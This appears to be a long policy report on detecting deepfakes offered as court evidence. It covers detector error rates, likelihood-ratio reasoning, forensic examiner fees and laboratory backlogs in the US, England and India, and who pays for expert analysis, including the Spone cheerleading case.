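Newer programs did much better in a test by Ali, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London. The test used 2,000 images made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 in the week of its release in April 2026, and 2,000 genuine photographs from Flickr. Of three free detectors, one caught 85.0 per cent of the AI images and wrongly flagged 16.8 per cent of the genuine ones. Another caught 79.1 per cent and wrongly flagged 5.5 per cent. The third wrongly flagged only one of the 2,000 photographs but caught just 7.5 per cent of the AI images. Its scores separated AI images from genuine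 ones, but at a level far below the standard cut-off, so a raw score can mislead even when the program has detected a real difference.

Hive's commercial detector caught 84 per cent of 200 AI images and flagged none of 200 genuine ones. With a sample that small, the true rate of false flags could be as high as 1.8 per cent. The detector also identified GPT-Image-2 as the source of many images, which suggests that Hive had already trained it on images from that generator. All the genuine photographs dated from 2014 or earlier. Current phones process their pictures far more heavily, so those pictures might produce more false flags.

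Developers' own figures tend to be higher than independent ones. The makers of one of Ali's free detectors claimed 89.2 per cent accuracy, but a later independent test found about 75 per cent. OpenAI said its detector caught 98.8 per cent of images from its own DALL-E 3 generator, but it had not designed the tool for other companies' generators, according to The Star's *OpenAI releases ‘deepfake’ detector to disinformation researchers* (2024).

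Some free checkers look for an invisible watermark that the generator adds. Google opened one to the public in October 2026, but it covers only images made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao (Novak, 2026, *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*). An image may still be fake if the checker finds no watermark, because it may have been made with another tool.

Even a correct flag may not settle whether the scene in a photograph is real. In November 2026 the US congressman Ro Khanna posted a photograph of himself watching football with his father. Public checkers flagged it as AI, and a note attached to the post called it AI-generated. Khanna had used AI to blur some family pictures, according to *Don't Be Like Ro Khanna* (Novak, 2026). AI had altered the file, as the checkers reported, but the scene was real. A party who uses AI to blur a child's face before filing a photograph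 in a custody case could have genuine evidence flagged in the same way.

### Poor recordings, other languages and other faces

Laboratory tests mostly use clean files, but the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force receives whatever people send, and anlen and Wojciak drew on its cases from March 2023 to April 2025. Its experts could not get a reliable result from a low-quality video that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine. Loud music obscured the useful traces in a recording attributed to the president of Georgia. A walkie-talkie conversation from the war in Sudan had different sound frequencies from the recordings used to train the detectors, and the results were inconclusive. In another Sudanese case, the tool could not process the local language.

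Darker skin combined with heavy compression also hindered the analysis of a video of a Ghanaian politician. Experts who looked at the datasets behind popular detectors found mostly white faces, and anlen and Wojciak write that the software was more likely to label footage of people who aren't white as fake. For a litigant in Accra or Khartoum, that raises the risk of a false accusation and lowers the value of a clean result. These individual cases don't give error rates, though, so nobody can work out from them how much worse a given detector is on, say, compressed Arabic speech.

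WITNESS turned this experience into a benchmark called TRIED, which is a checklist and doesn't produce an accuracy score. Its six criteria are that a tool should handle real-world media, explain its results clearly, be accessible to the people who need it, treat different groups fairly, stay up to date as generators change, and work alongside other ways of verifying a file. The original report, anlen and Wojciak's *TRIED* (2025), adds questions for developers, such as whether they tested the tool on real-world content before release and trained it on the formats that messaging apps use. A court could put those questions to anyone who offers a detector score as evidence.

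The same cases show that honest parties have the harder job, because it is easier to point to a trace of manipulation than to prove there was none. When a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a genuine video of his own speech as a deepfake, the experts concluded that it was authentic but found this difficult to demonstrate.

### What OpenAI and Meta told the rule-makers

On 15 October 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules opened its meeting in Boston with a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee that AI images keep improving and that she does not believe there will be a scientific method for detecting them. She added that no universal check exists because each company runs its own watermarking system, and that these systems will improve but will not become completely reliable. Devin Norder, a director of product management at Meta,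 said people cannot tell material made by recent models from authentic material, and that making such material now takes little money or time.

Norder's point about people matches the measurements for the best generators. Anderson's point is a forecast, as Brinsa notes, and it was not yet true of images from Anderson's own company in spring 2026, when Hive's detector could still catch most of them. Anderson and Norder both work on labelling AI content at its source, so they know the subject well but have a professional stake in the alternative to detection. The panel also included independent specialists, such as Hany Farid of Dartmouth and James Horan of the US standards institute NIST. Detectors may still be useful today, but a court would be unwise to build a permanent rule around them, because next year's generator may defeat them.

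### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 10,000 files reach the courts and 100 of them are fake. A detector that catches 99 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine files would flag 99 fakes and 99 genuine files, so only half of the flagged files would be fake. A weaker detector that catches 80 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of genuine files would flag 80 fakes and 990 genuine files, so only about 7 per cent of the flagged files would be fake.

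The strength of a flag is its likelihood ratio, the rate at which the detector flags fakes divided by the rate at which it flags genuine files. The ratio is 99 for the better detector and 8 for the weaker one. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) gives the standard formula for turning the ratio into a probability. If L is the ratio and p is the probability before the test that the file is fake, the probability after a flag is Lp ÷ (Lp + 1 − p). With L at 99 and p at 0.01, that is 0.99 ÷ 1.98, or one half.

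The answer depends heavily on p.

| Chance that the file is fake before the test | After a flag, 99%/1% detector | After a flag, 80%/10% detector | After a clean result, 80%/10% detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 47% | 2% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 89% | 18% |

No one knows what share of the files offered in court are fake. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reports Farid's estimate that half of the widely viewed content on the internet is fake, but that figure can't be applied to a voice note in a tenancy dispute. The judge has to estimate how likely the file is to be fake from the cheap steps, the questions about custody and the other evidence. If the tenant kept the original message, and it replies to one she sent, a flag from the weaker detector should barely change that estimate. If she has only a re-recorded copy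 and keeps changing her account, the judge should take the same flag seriously.

A clean result has its own likelihood ratio in favour of the file, which is the share of genuine files that the detector clears divided by the share of fakes that it clears. For the weaker detector this is 90 ÷ 20, or 4.5. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva suggest that a party should need a ratio of at least 10 to meet Rule 901 by technical means, though the rule contains no number. The general AI models in the SLED test cleared every genuine photograph but also about 94 per cent of the images from Google's strongest generator. Against that generator, their clean result has a ratio of about 1.06, so it gives the honest owner of a genuine photograph almost no evidence to show a judge.

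### Making detectors agree

Ali proposes acting on a flag only when another detector confirms it, and compares this with Scots criminal law, under which one witness's testimony alone cannot prove a crucial fact. When one flag was enough, the three free detectors caught 95.7 per cent of the AI images but wrongly flagged 20.7 per cent of the genuine ones. When at least two had to agree, false flags fell to 1.7 per cent and detection to 69.5 per cent. When all three had to agree, there were no false flags, but they caught only 6.5 per cent of the AI images.

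For a court, the middle option is clearly better. It raises the likelihood ratio of a flag from under 5 to about 42. Where 1 file in 100 is fake, the chance that a flagged file is fake therefore rises from roughly 4 per cent to 30 per cent. That is still well below 50 per cent, and three in ten fakes would now go undetected. Ali acknowledges that a single detector with a stricter cut-off involves the same kind of trade-off, but did not compare the two approaches.

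Agreement between detectors adds more evidence when they make different mistakes. If two detectors each had a ratio of 99 and their errors were unrelated, flags from both would have a combined ratio of 9,801 and raise a 1 per cent suspicion to 99 per cent. If the second simply repeated the errors of the first, its flag would add nothing and the figure would stay at 50 per cent. Real detectors fall somewhere in between. Ali found only modest overlap in what the programs caught. But in the SLED test, all four general models missed the same 38.8 per cent of synthetic images, when unrelated errors would have led all four to miss only about 10 per cent. A litigant who reports that four chatbots agree about a photograph has therefore done much less checking than it seems.

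People and software often make different mistakes, so Tan and colleagues recommend combining them. In their comparison, most people were right and most of the AI models were wrong on 18.8 per cent of all images, while the reverse was true on 10.4 per cent. Most people and most models were wrong on another 15.2 per cent, and for those images a court would need something other than further examination of the picture.

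### Why a score cannot replace the expert, and what it can do

Pochron calls every verification tool on the market a black box because outsiders cannot see how it calculates its percentage. The opposing lawyer cannot cross-examine the software about why it flagged a file, but an expert can explain the result, say how the tool performs on compressed files, check whether the AI edit was only a blur, and weigh the score against the metadata and the custody record. In a WITNESS case about a recording of the Ghanaian president, human analysts noticed that their own detector had raised a false alarm.

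Even the weaker detector is useful as a first filter, though. It would flag 1,070 of the 10,000 files, including 80 of the 100 fakes. Court staff could then ask for the original file and custody history in about a tenth of cases instead of all of them. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier also want technical screening to be a routine part of the inquiry, with the outcome not depending on any single tool.

What happens after a file is flagged determines who bears the burden. If the flag leads to two more questions, the 990 people with genuine files lose an hour each. If each of them must hire an expert, the detector creates far more expense than it saves, and poor litigants will drop real evidence. The free tools that small courts and litigants without lawyers are most likely to have access to were also the ones with high rates of false flags in Ali's test.

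### Examining the device

The most demanding step is source-device examination, in which a forensic examiner studies the phone, camera or computer that a file supposedly came from. The examiner first copies the device's storage without altering it and calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the copied data. The examiner then searches the copy for the original file, the messaging app's own records, deleted versions and traces of editing or AI software. For a photograph or video, the examiner can also take test pictures with the camera and compare the faint noise pattern its sensor leaves with the pattern in the file, though heavy compression weakens that pattern.

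This work needs extraction equipment, licensed software updated for new phones, and an examiner whom a court will accept as an expert. It can tie a file to a particular device and date, or show that the supposed original was never there, which a detector cannot do. It fails when the device is lost, wiped or locked, or when the other side has it and the judge won't order access, as in *Martinez*. It also cannot prove that the scene or speech in front of the device was what the party says it was.

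Examining the tenant's phone could show that the voice note arrived through the app from the landlord's account on the evening she claims, and that the stored file has not changed since. That would largely rule out her having made it herself and put it on her phone afterwards. It would not show whether the landlord spoke the words or someone else with access to his account sent an imitation of his voice. To find that out, the examiner would want his phone as well.

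## What does an examination cost, and where are there too few examiners?

A private forensic examiner in the United States usually charges between $350 and $550 an hour. That range comes from ComplexDiscovery's *The Pricing Pulse* (2026), a survey of 53 people who work with electronic evidence, nearly all of them in the United States. For analysing a device and writing the report, about 55 per cent gave a rate in that range and 30 per cent gave a lower one. Copying the data from a phone costs extra, and about half the respondents reported a price above $350 per phone. Testimony costs the most, and more than a quarter of respondents put it above $550 an hour.

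The survey did not ask how many hours the work takes. The Oregon Public Defense Commission pays for experts when a defendant cannot afford a lawyer. Its *Schedule of Guideline Amounts* (2025) allows 20 hours for an audio, video or photo analyst and 25 hours for a phone or computer analyst, both at $165 to $300 an hour. The phone analyst also gets $2,175 per device for extracting the data.

The table applies Oregon's hours to both sets of rates. It assumes that a private examiner charges $350 to copy a phone and that testimony takes eight hours.

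| Work | Private US rates | Oregon public defence rates |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of a recording or photograph, 20 hours | $7,000–$11,000 | $3,300–$6,000 |
| Examination of one phone, 25 hours plus copying | $9,100–$14,100 | $6,300–$9,675 |
| Both, plus eight hours of testimony | $18,900–$29,500 | $10,920–$18,075 |

Delfino wrote that an expert can cost tens of thousands of dollars but gave no breakdown. That figure fits the last row. It would also fit the tenant's case if an examiner had to study both her phone and the landlord's, or if each side hired its own expert. It is too high for analyzing one recording in a case that settles before anyone testifies.

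The hours are the least certain part of this estimate. Oregon's are budgeting guidelines, and a real dispute may take more or less time. The Tennessee Courts' *Fee Schedule for Experts & Investigators* initially allows a cell phone expert up to 40 hours and $7,800, its highest initial limit for any expert. At private rates, 40 hours would cost $14,000 to $22,000, though some of that work is probably tracing where a phone was, which has little to do with whether a recording is genuine. The private survey did not price audio and video analysis separately, so the first row of the table uses the rate for examining devices.

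Oregon's extraction fee is worth between seven and 13 hours of the analyst's time. It presumably helps pay for the equipment and licensed software, which are largely fixed costs. A busy firm can spread them over hundreds of phones, but an examiner in a small town has to recover them from a few clients or do without the tools.

### What public funds pay

US courts and public defence agencies pay very different rates for the same kind of work. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama allows $150 an hour for computer forensics in its *Presumptive Hourly Fee Schedule for Expert Services Provided in Criminal Justice Acts*. So does NCIDS (2026), the North Carolina agency that pays for the defence of people who can't afford a lawyer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona sets $300 in its *Notice Regarding CJA Service Provider Rates* (2025). Yavapai County, also in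 Arizona, pays $350 but requires specific approval first.

Specialists in recordings often earn less than specialists in phones. Arizona's federal court allows a media analyst $150 an hour, half what it allows a phone analyst. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the federal courts in the western states, lists $125 to $200 for an audio, video or photo analyst and $175 to $300 for a phone or computer analyst. An examiner who could charge a private client $350 an hour gives up $200 an hour by taking a case at the Arizona rate. Some will still do so, but a defence lawyer who suspects a recording is a voice clone has to find an examiner willing to accept that rate.

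A limit on the total can matter more than the hourly rate. According to U.S. Courts, federal defence funds in 2026 pay each expert up to $3,000 with a judge's prior approval and up to $1,000 without it, although a court can authorise more in unusual cases. At Arizona's rates, $3,000 buys 20 hours from a media analyst, the same number as in Oregon's guideline, but only ten hours from a phone examiner, for whom Oregon allows 25.

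In England and Wales, criminal legal aid pays a computer expert £83 an hour. The rate was £90 in 2011 and £72 from December 2013, according to the *Guidance on the Remuneration of Expert Witnesses in Crime Cases* (2026), so it is lower than it was 15 years ago even before adjusting for inflation. A voice recognition expert gets £107.64 an hour outside London and £82.80 in London, so twenty hours of work would cost £2,153 or £1,656 respectively.

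The English list of expert rates includes voice recognition and facial mapping, but it has no category for deciding whether AI made a recording. The Legal Aid Agency assesses unlisted experts one by one, using the listed rates as a guide, and may ask the lawyer for more than one quotation. It can pay more than a listed rate if the evidence is key to the case and either the material needs a very senior expert or very few experts could deal with it. Deepfake work might well qualify. The lawyer must first show that other experts were too expensive or unavailable, though a note of a telephone call can be enough. A lawyer who hires the expert without approval may still recover the fee later, but risks the agency finding it unreasonable.

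### What the dispute is worth

In the tenant's $3,000 claim, a report that raised her chance of winning from 50 to 90 per cent was worth at most $1,200 to her. At $350 an hour, that buys less than three and a half hours of an examiner's time, which might be enough to read the file's metadata, compare its structure with other voice notes from the same app and write a short letter. It would not pay for the analysis in the first row of the table, which costs two to four times her claim.

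California's small-claims courts hear individuals' claims of up to $12,500. Even at that limit, a report with the same effect on the chance of winning would be worth only $5,000, less than the cheapest private analysis in the table. On these assumptions, a $7,000 report would make sense only in a dispute worth at least $17,500.

Family cases are different because the main stake may be a child or a home, so parents cannot use a sum in dispute to decide when to stop spending. The father in the English case of the doctored recording could reasonably have paid more for an expert report than he would have paid to win any small claim. Only parents with savings can do this, even if those without savings have equally good evidence. Eviction cases can be similar, because a tenant who owes little rent still has to find somewhere else to live if they lose.

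American prices are a poor guide to fees elsewhere, as ComplexDiscovery warns. An examiner in Lucknow or Nairobi pays lower wages and rent and may charge much less. But extraction tools and forensic software are sold internationally, so their prices probably vary less between countries than incomes do. For a litigant living on $10 a day, a $7,000 analysis would cost 700 days' income. If a local examiner charged a tenth as much, it would still cost 70 days' income, before any spending on food, rent or a lawyer.

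### India's public laboratories

Where few people can pay a private examiner, most depend on state laboratories. India had seven central, 32 state and 97 regional forensic laboratories as of 2024, according to government figures reported by Deccan Herald, or roughly one for every ten million people. Most of these laboratories also have to handle blood, drugs, poisons and weapons, so fewer can examine a voice note.

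In February 2026 the Indian government gave parliament a list showing which state laboratories had a cyber forensic division, which examines phones, computers and digital files (Aviation & Defence Universe, 2026). Of the 32 states and territories on the list, 27 had a division and three were setting one up. The other two, tiny Sikkim and Madhya Pradesh, a state of more than 70 million people, had none.

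The national cyber laboratory in Hyderabad had 181 cases waiting for its four in-house experts and five contract staff, or about 20 cases per person. Hyderabad is more than 600 kilometres from Bhopal, the capital of Madhya Pradesh, so a court there may have to send a phone that far and arrange for the examiner to testify by video. The government had approved 1.27 billion rupees for six more national cyber laboratories, including one in Bhopal, but had used only about 18 per cent of it.

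According to the same answer, the central government does not keep a national count of the cases waiting at state cyber laboratories, or of their posts and vacancies. The average wait for a phone examination across India therefore can't be calculated from central records. Most of the available figures cover all forensic work together.

The News Minute's *Despite staff shortage, POCSO cases handled swiftly* (2025) reports that 49.1 per cent of posts for forensic scientists in India are vacant, citing the India Justice Report, an independent assessment of the police, courts, prisons and legal aid. Telangana had the highest vacancy rate, 91 per cent. In West Bengal, according to Millennium Post, between 40 and 50 per cent of approved forensic posts are unfilled, and two laboratories serve more than 100 million people.

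Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, has the clearest figures on delay. In October 2026 the Allahabad High Court found that one state laboratory and 12 regional ones were too few for the state's size and population (Upadhyay, *UP's Forensic Lab Infra Insufficient Considering State's Size, Population*, 2026). A month later the state told the court that about 19,500 cases were waiting for reports. Its 18 forensic units received about 12,000 new cases a year, or 1,000 a month, and completed about 800 a month (NYOOOZ, *Lucknow bench questions Uttar Pradesh over forensic-report backlog and lab delays*, 2026).

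The laboratories finish 800 cases a month, or 9,600 a year, which is 2,400 fewer than they receive. Even if no new cases came in, they would need about two years to clear the backlog. A new case would wait about that long if the laboratories took cases in strict order. The court has ordered the senior official responsible to answer in a personal sworn statement.

Delhi may show how quickly a backlog can shrink. Its home minister said pending cases had fallen from 27,585 in June 2025 to 7,178 at the end of July 2026. The laboratory had hired 247 scientific staff on contract and was completing more than 3,000 cases a month, according to The Pioneer's *Delhi FSL cuts case pendency by 72%* (2026). But in September the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026), reporting on the approval of a new laboratory, put pending reports above 20,000. The two figures may count different things, or Jagran may have used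 an older number.

| Laboratory | Cases waiting | Completed each month | Time to clear them if no more arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh, November 2026 | about 19,500 | about 800 | about 24 months |
| Delhi, the minister's figure, July 2026 | 7,178 | more than 3,000 | under two and a half months |
| Delhi, Jagran's figure, September 2026 | more than 20,000 | more than 3,000 | about seven months |

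On either figure for Delhi, the wait is much shorter than in Uttar Pradesh. The main difference is output. Delhi completes nearly four times as many cases a month for a population less than a fifth of the size. If the minister's figure is right, a government can cut a large backlog in about a year by hiring people. Digital work may be harder to speed up this way, because a new chemist cannot take over from a phone examiner. In August 2026, when the minister announced the improvement, the Delhi High Court was still pressing for a report on data copied from mobile phones in a child sexual abuse case. The court expected the laboratory to deliver it within four weeks, according to webindia123's *Delhi HC directs FSL to submit report in four weeks* (2026).

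### Shortages in wealthy countries

The United States has a large private market, but specialists there also describe a shortage of examiners. Hany Farid told an American Bar Association webinar in early 2024 that examiners who can do this work are "fairly few and far between", according to Government Technology's *Keeping Deepfakes Out of Court May Take Shared Effort*. He said a good analyst has dozens of techniques and needs time to apply them. In July 2025, Axios also reported that there were too few forensic analysts to check suspected AI fakes. Neither report includes a count of examiners. Farid may have an interest in describing a shortage because he co-founded a company that sells this kind of analysis, but a shortage is plausible anyway because the skill takes years to learn and was rarely needed until recently.

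The shortage affects parties with little money more than large companies. A large company can pay a firm in another city to send someone, and Caesars had no trouble producing a forensic analyst in *DeMissie*. A public defender in a rural county has to find someone who accepts the public rate, wait for approval and pay for travel out of the same budget. English legal aid caps pay for an expert's travelling time at £40 an hour, less than half the rate for a computer expert's work. A city examiner therefore earns less for the same number of hours when a case is far away.

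Oregon's fee schedule allows up to $6,000 for someone to analyse a recording, which is generous by the standards of public defence, but a defendant without a lawyer has nobody to apply for it. The number of people in Oregon without the lawyer the state owed them peaked at over 4,000 in February 2025 and fell to just under 3,000 by the end of October. Oregon Legislature papers describe a crisis concentrated in six counties, including Multnomah, home to Portland, and Coos, on the southern coast.

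Public money can also arrive late. For four and a half months in 2025, the US government stopped paying the private lawyers who defend poor people in federal court. Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026) reports that about $98 million in lawyers' bills was outstanding when payments resumed in mid-November. Congress then fully funded the programme for the 2026 fiscal year, and the government paid what it owed. The same fund pays for defence experts, so a small forensic firm may now prefer clients who pay within 30 days.

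In 2021 Pennsylvania prosecutors accused Raffaela Spone of making AI-manipulated videos to harass her daughter's cheerleading rivals. She denied it but could not afford a forensic examination. According to Delfino, a private firm offered to examine the files for free only after the case attracted national attention. Prosecutors later admitted that they could not prove the videos were fake. Delfino thinks Spone might otherwise have been convicted on evidence that nobody had checked. A tenant with a disputed voice note is unlikely to get the same publicity.

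### What waiting costs

A long queue at the laboratory doesn't raise the fee, but it harms the parties in other ways. A defendant in custody suffers most, while the prosecution loses much less by waiting. Suppose a man in jail says that an incriminating voice note is synthetic, and the report takes two years. If the offence usually brings a sentence of 18 months, he will have served more than that before anyone knows whether he was right. He might get out sooner by pleading guilty, even if the recording is fake.

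Judges can limit this harm. In one case, the Allahabad High Court barred officials from taking coercive action against the petitioners until the next hearing. But a defendant needs a lawyer and a hearing to get such an order, and someone with neither will wait without that protection.

Delay also puts the evidence at risk. An examiner may need the phone for days, and a police laboratory with a backlog may keep it for months. For someone with only one phone, that can mean losing access to a bank account, work messages and family contacts, or buying a replacement. If she keeps the phone while she waits, she may break it, lose it or delete the message by accident. Joseph Pochron told Axios about cases in which someone had forwarded an email and the investigators could not find the original. Without it, they may have lost the metadata that could settle the question. A company that stores its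 messages on a managed server is much less likely to lose them during a two-year wait.

Civil courts may not wait for an examiner's report. An eviction hearing can take place within weeks, and a judge who has to rule then will do so without the report. A claimant who cannot get a report before the deadline may drop the claim or accept a low offer, and no court record will show that the cost of checking was the reason.

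If a court waits for the laboratory, a backlog makes the deepfake defence more useful to a dishonest party. The landlord's one-sentence objection might delay the case by two years where examiners are scarce, compared with a week where they are plentiful. In the meantime the tenant has to keep her phone safe, stay in touch with her witnesses and return for each hearing. A judge therefore has more reason to ask for specific evidence of fakery before sending a file for examination where the queue is long, even though an honest challenger there will find such evidence harder to get.

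### When the police run the laboratory

Even when a public laboratory charges litigants nothing, it can serve one side better than the other. Police still control forensic laboratories in several Indian states, including Gujarat, Maharashtra, Rajasthan and Karnataka, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's *India Justice Report 2025* (2025), which notes concerns about the laboratories' independence. The police investigate the case, choose which devices to send and write the questions that the laboratory answers. If an officer asks only whether a phone contains a certain video, the examiner may never consider whether AI made it.

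When a police laboratory examines evidence, the defence receives a report on a question it did not choose. To test the answer, it needs the original data and someone who can interpret them. A defendant who can afford it can hire a private examiner to repeat the work. Otherwise, the defence lawyer can cross-examine the laboratory's expert, but without technical help may not know which settings, missing files or untested assumptions to ask about. Even an honest and careful police examiner may miss an explanation that only the defence had reason to look for.

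The laboratory also decides whose case comes first. Telangana's laboratory finished all its reports in child sexual abuse cases within a month despite its vacancies, its director said in October 2025. That is a sensible priority, but it leaves the staff less time for other cases. Almost any public laboratory would put a private tenancy dispute near the end of its list, if it accepted the case at all.

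A petition in the Delhi High Court asks for free forensic experts for people who qualify for legal aid, because Indian law requires an expert's involvement in certifying electronic evidence. Without this help, they could be at a disadvantage against opponents who can hire an expert, according to the petition as Jha describes it in *Delhi HC seeks response from NALSA, Centre on PIL*. On 19 August 2026 the court issued notice, which invites a response but does not decide the merits (Thapliyal, *Delhi High Court Issues Notice On PIL Seeking Free Forensic Assistance*, 2026). If the petition succeeds, the legal aid authorities will need to find independent examiners as well as the money to pay them, competing for recruits with public laboratories that cannot fill half their own scientific posts.

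## Who pays the expert under present rules?

The United States, England and Wales, Brazil and India have different rules on who pays an examiner's fee when the work begins and who bears the cost when the case ends. In all four, a person accused of a crime can usually get more help with the fee than a person in a civil dispute.

### Civil cases in the United States

Under the American rule, each side pays its own costs whether it wins or loses. A statute, contract or court rule can shift costs by making one party pay another's. But Delfino notes that few US cost-shifting statutes cover experts.

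The Supreme Court made expert fees harder to recover in *Crawford Fitting Co. v. J.T. Gibbons, Inc.* (1987). The winning side in an antitrust case had asked the loser to repay about $86,000 in expert fees. The Court held that, unless a statute or contract explicitly allows more, a federal judge can award only the fee that Congress sets for any witness. That fee was $30 a day then and is now $40, plus travel and living expenses. A claimant who wins after paying $7,000 for an analysis of a recording and calling the examiner to testify for one day therefore gets back $40 plus the examiner's travel and living expenses.

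Some state rules are more generous. In California, a party who rejects a settlement offer and then does worse at trial may have to pay for the experts the other side used after making the offer. California judges can also order the richer spouse in a divorce to pay towards the poorer one's legal costs.

In federal court, a party can ask the opponent in writing to admit that a document is genuine. If the opponent refuses and the party later proves that it is, Rule 37(c)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure normally requires the judge to make the opponent pay the reasonable expenses of the proof. That wording is broad enough to include an examiner's fee. The opponent can avoid paying by showing reasonable grounds for believing the item was fake, so the financial risk falls on those who deny genuine evidence out of habit. But the party offering the evidence must still pay the examiner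 first, and small-claims courts generally have no such procedure.

A judge can also appoint an expert under Rule 706. In most civil cases the parties then pay the expert, in the proportions and at the time the judge directs. The equal split that Delfino describes is common, but the rule does not require it. In *U.S. Marshals Service v. Means* (1984), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit read the rule as allowing a judge to make one party advance the whole fee when the other is poor. The winner can recover a court-appointed expert's fee as part of the costs, without the $40 limit.

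A court-appointed expert is probably the best option for a poor litigant facing a rich one in a federal civil case, but the judge has to be willing to appoint one. In a Federal Judicial Center study published in 1993, only about a fifth of the federal trial judges surveyed had ever done so. That figure is old, and suspected deepfakes may give judges more reason to appoint experts.

Someone too poor to pay a federal filing fee can ask the court to waive it, but the waiver does not cover an expert's fees. In *Boring v. Kozakiewicz* (1987), the Third Circuit refused to make the public pay for the medical experts a group of prisoners needed for their claims. According to Delfino, no government programme pays for forensic experts in civil cases, and legal aid groups may lack the money or technical knowledge to help. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings and investors who fund lawsuits usually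 don't pay for forensic testing either.

The gap is particularly serious in family courts, where many people have no lawyer. ABA Journal's *The End of Reality?* gives the example of a photograph of bruises that could change someone's life, with nobody obviously responsible for paying an expert to check it.

### Poor defendants in the United States

Glen Burton Ake, charged with two murders in Oklahoma, wanted to argue that he had been insane, but the state would not pay for a psychiatrist. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the state had to give him access to one because his sanity was likely to be a significant factor at trial. The Court weighed what the defendant stood to lose, what the help would cost the state, and how much an expert would reduce the risk of a wrong verdict. Many US courts have since applied this reasoning to other kinds of expert. The ruling does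 not entitle defendants to an expert of their choice.

If only a recording connects a defendant to a crime and he says the voice is synthetic, he has a good argument for an audio examiner under *Ake*. But he has to give the judge reasons for needing one. In *Caldwell v. Mississippi*, decided the same year, the Supreme Court let stand a refusal to pay for fingerprint and ballistics experts because the defendant had said little more than that they would be useful. A defendant often needs an examiner to find the specific flaw in a recording that would justify hiring one.

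In federal prosecutions, the Criminal Justice Act can pay for some expert help. At the rates that Arizona's federal court allows, the $1,000 that a lawyer can spend without asking the judge first buys more than six hours from a recording analyst, or about three from a phone examiner. The lawyer can use the expert's early opinion to support a request for the $3,000 available with the judge's approval.

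The official guide to the Act, U.S. Courts' *Chapter 3, § 310*, describes a more generous scheme than those limits suggest. The limit applies to each expert separately, so a phone examiner and an audio analyst can each receive $3,000. The trial judge and the chief judge of the regional appeals court can approve more for work of "unusual character or duration". People who have hired their own lawyer qualify if they cannot also afford the expert, and people without a lawyer can apply too. The judge considers the request in private, so prosecutors do not learn that the defence doubts a recording. U.S. Courts reports that more than 90 per cent of federal criminal defendants have a court-appointed lawyer, who can make the request for them.

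The government ultimately pays the expert, but often only after months of work. *The Impact of Criminal Justice Act Payment Delays*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), explains that private lawyers working under the Act are normally paid only after a case ends. The guide encourages courts to pay experts at regular intervals when a case lasts more than 90 days or the bills exceed $4,000.

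During the 2025 funding gap, experts also had to wait to be paid, and a right to an expert is of little use if no expert will work on those terms. Lawyers in a New Mexico drug case told the court that experts there were refusing the work, according to CBS News. Bloomberg Government's *Court Experts Strained by US Funding Lapse Caused by Shutdown* reports that a federal judge in the same state paused a death penalty case. Some contractors in western Virginia also stayed away because they feared being paid late or not at all, according to *CJA panel attorneys to receive full compensation after payment lapse* (Boleman, 2026).

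States run their own schemes for paying experts. A training session for North Carolina defence lawyers in August 2025 used a case much like the tenant's, in which a client named Jonny has supposedly left a threatening voicemail for a school principal. The voice sounds like his, but he says someone cloned it. The slides (UNC School of Government, 2025) suggest asking colleagues and searching a database to find an expert, and give the number of the court form for requesting the fee. Delfino told ABA Journal that the government should pay for the analysis when it offers a recording that the defendant calls a deepfake, because the prosecution carries the burden of proof. She added that whether the government pays depends on the resources available.

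*Hinton v. Alabama* (2014) shows the harm a misunderstood fee limit can do. Alabama charged Anthony Ray Hinton with two murders in 1985, and the case depended on whether the bullets came from his mother's revolver. His lawyer mistakenly believed that state law allowed only $1,000 for experts, $500 for each murder. He hired the only person he could find at that price, though he considered the man inadequate, and the jury convicted Hinton.

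Alabama had abolished the limit more than a year before Hinton's arrest, and the trial judge had invited the lawyer to ask for more money if he needed it. The Supreme Court held that the lawyer's failure to check the law fell below the standard the Constitution requires. It sent the case back to the state courts to decide whether a better expert could have changed the verdict. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2015, after Hinton had spent nearly 30 years in prison. A federal defence lawyer who treats today's $3,000 limit as final could make the same mistake.

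### The Spone case

Court records complicate Delfino's account of Raffaela Spone, the Pennsylvania mother accused of making deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading rivals.

In 2020, coaches and parents at a cheerleading gym received anonymous messages, pictures and videos about three girls. Police traced the messages to Spone. In March 2021 prosecutors charged her with three counts of cyber harassment of a child and three of harassment, and the district attorney, Matt Weintraub, told reporters she had used deepfake technology. The best-known item was a video that appeared to show one of the girls vaping.

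The police had not examined the original file, only a phone recording of the video playing on another screen. The officer who judged the video a fake told The Daily Dot that he had relied on his "naked eye" (*Case against ‘deepfake mom’ falls apart after prosecutors backtrack*). An expert who later looked at the video could not reach a firm conclusion from a recording of a screen, according to Inside Edition's *Mom Accused of Creating 'Deepfakes' of Cheerleaders Says Damage Is Done*. Gizmodo reports that Spone's lawyer alleged the girl's original phone was gone before the defence expert could examine it. So even a well-funded defence might have failed to prove the video genuine by technical means.

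Interviewing the people at the sleepover would have been cheaper and could have helped more. Another teenager said in a sworn statement after the trial that she had been in the room when a friend filmed the video. An investigator could have found her by asking who was there. North Carolina pays a licensed private investigator $55 an hour in potentially capital cases, according to Indigent Defense Services' *Expert Fee and Expense Applications* (2026). At that rate, ten hours of interviews would cost $550.

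Accounts conflict on who paid for Spone's expert. Delfino says Spone could not pay and depended on the free help that press attention brought. But Spone said in her civil lawsuit that she spent considerable resources on her defence, including hiring an expert, according to the federal trial judge's opinion in *Rafaella Marie Spone v. Matthew J. Reiss* (Scott, 2024). Both accounts could be true if the firm's free work covered only part of what she needed. The case supports Delfino's point that help may depend on publicity, but it is weak evidence that Spone paid nothing.

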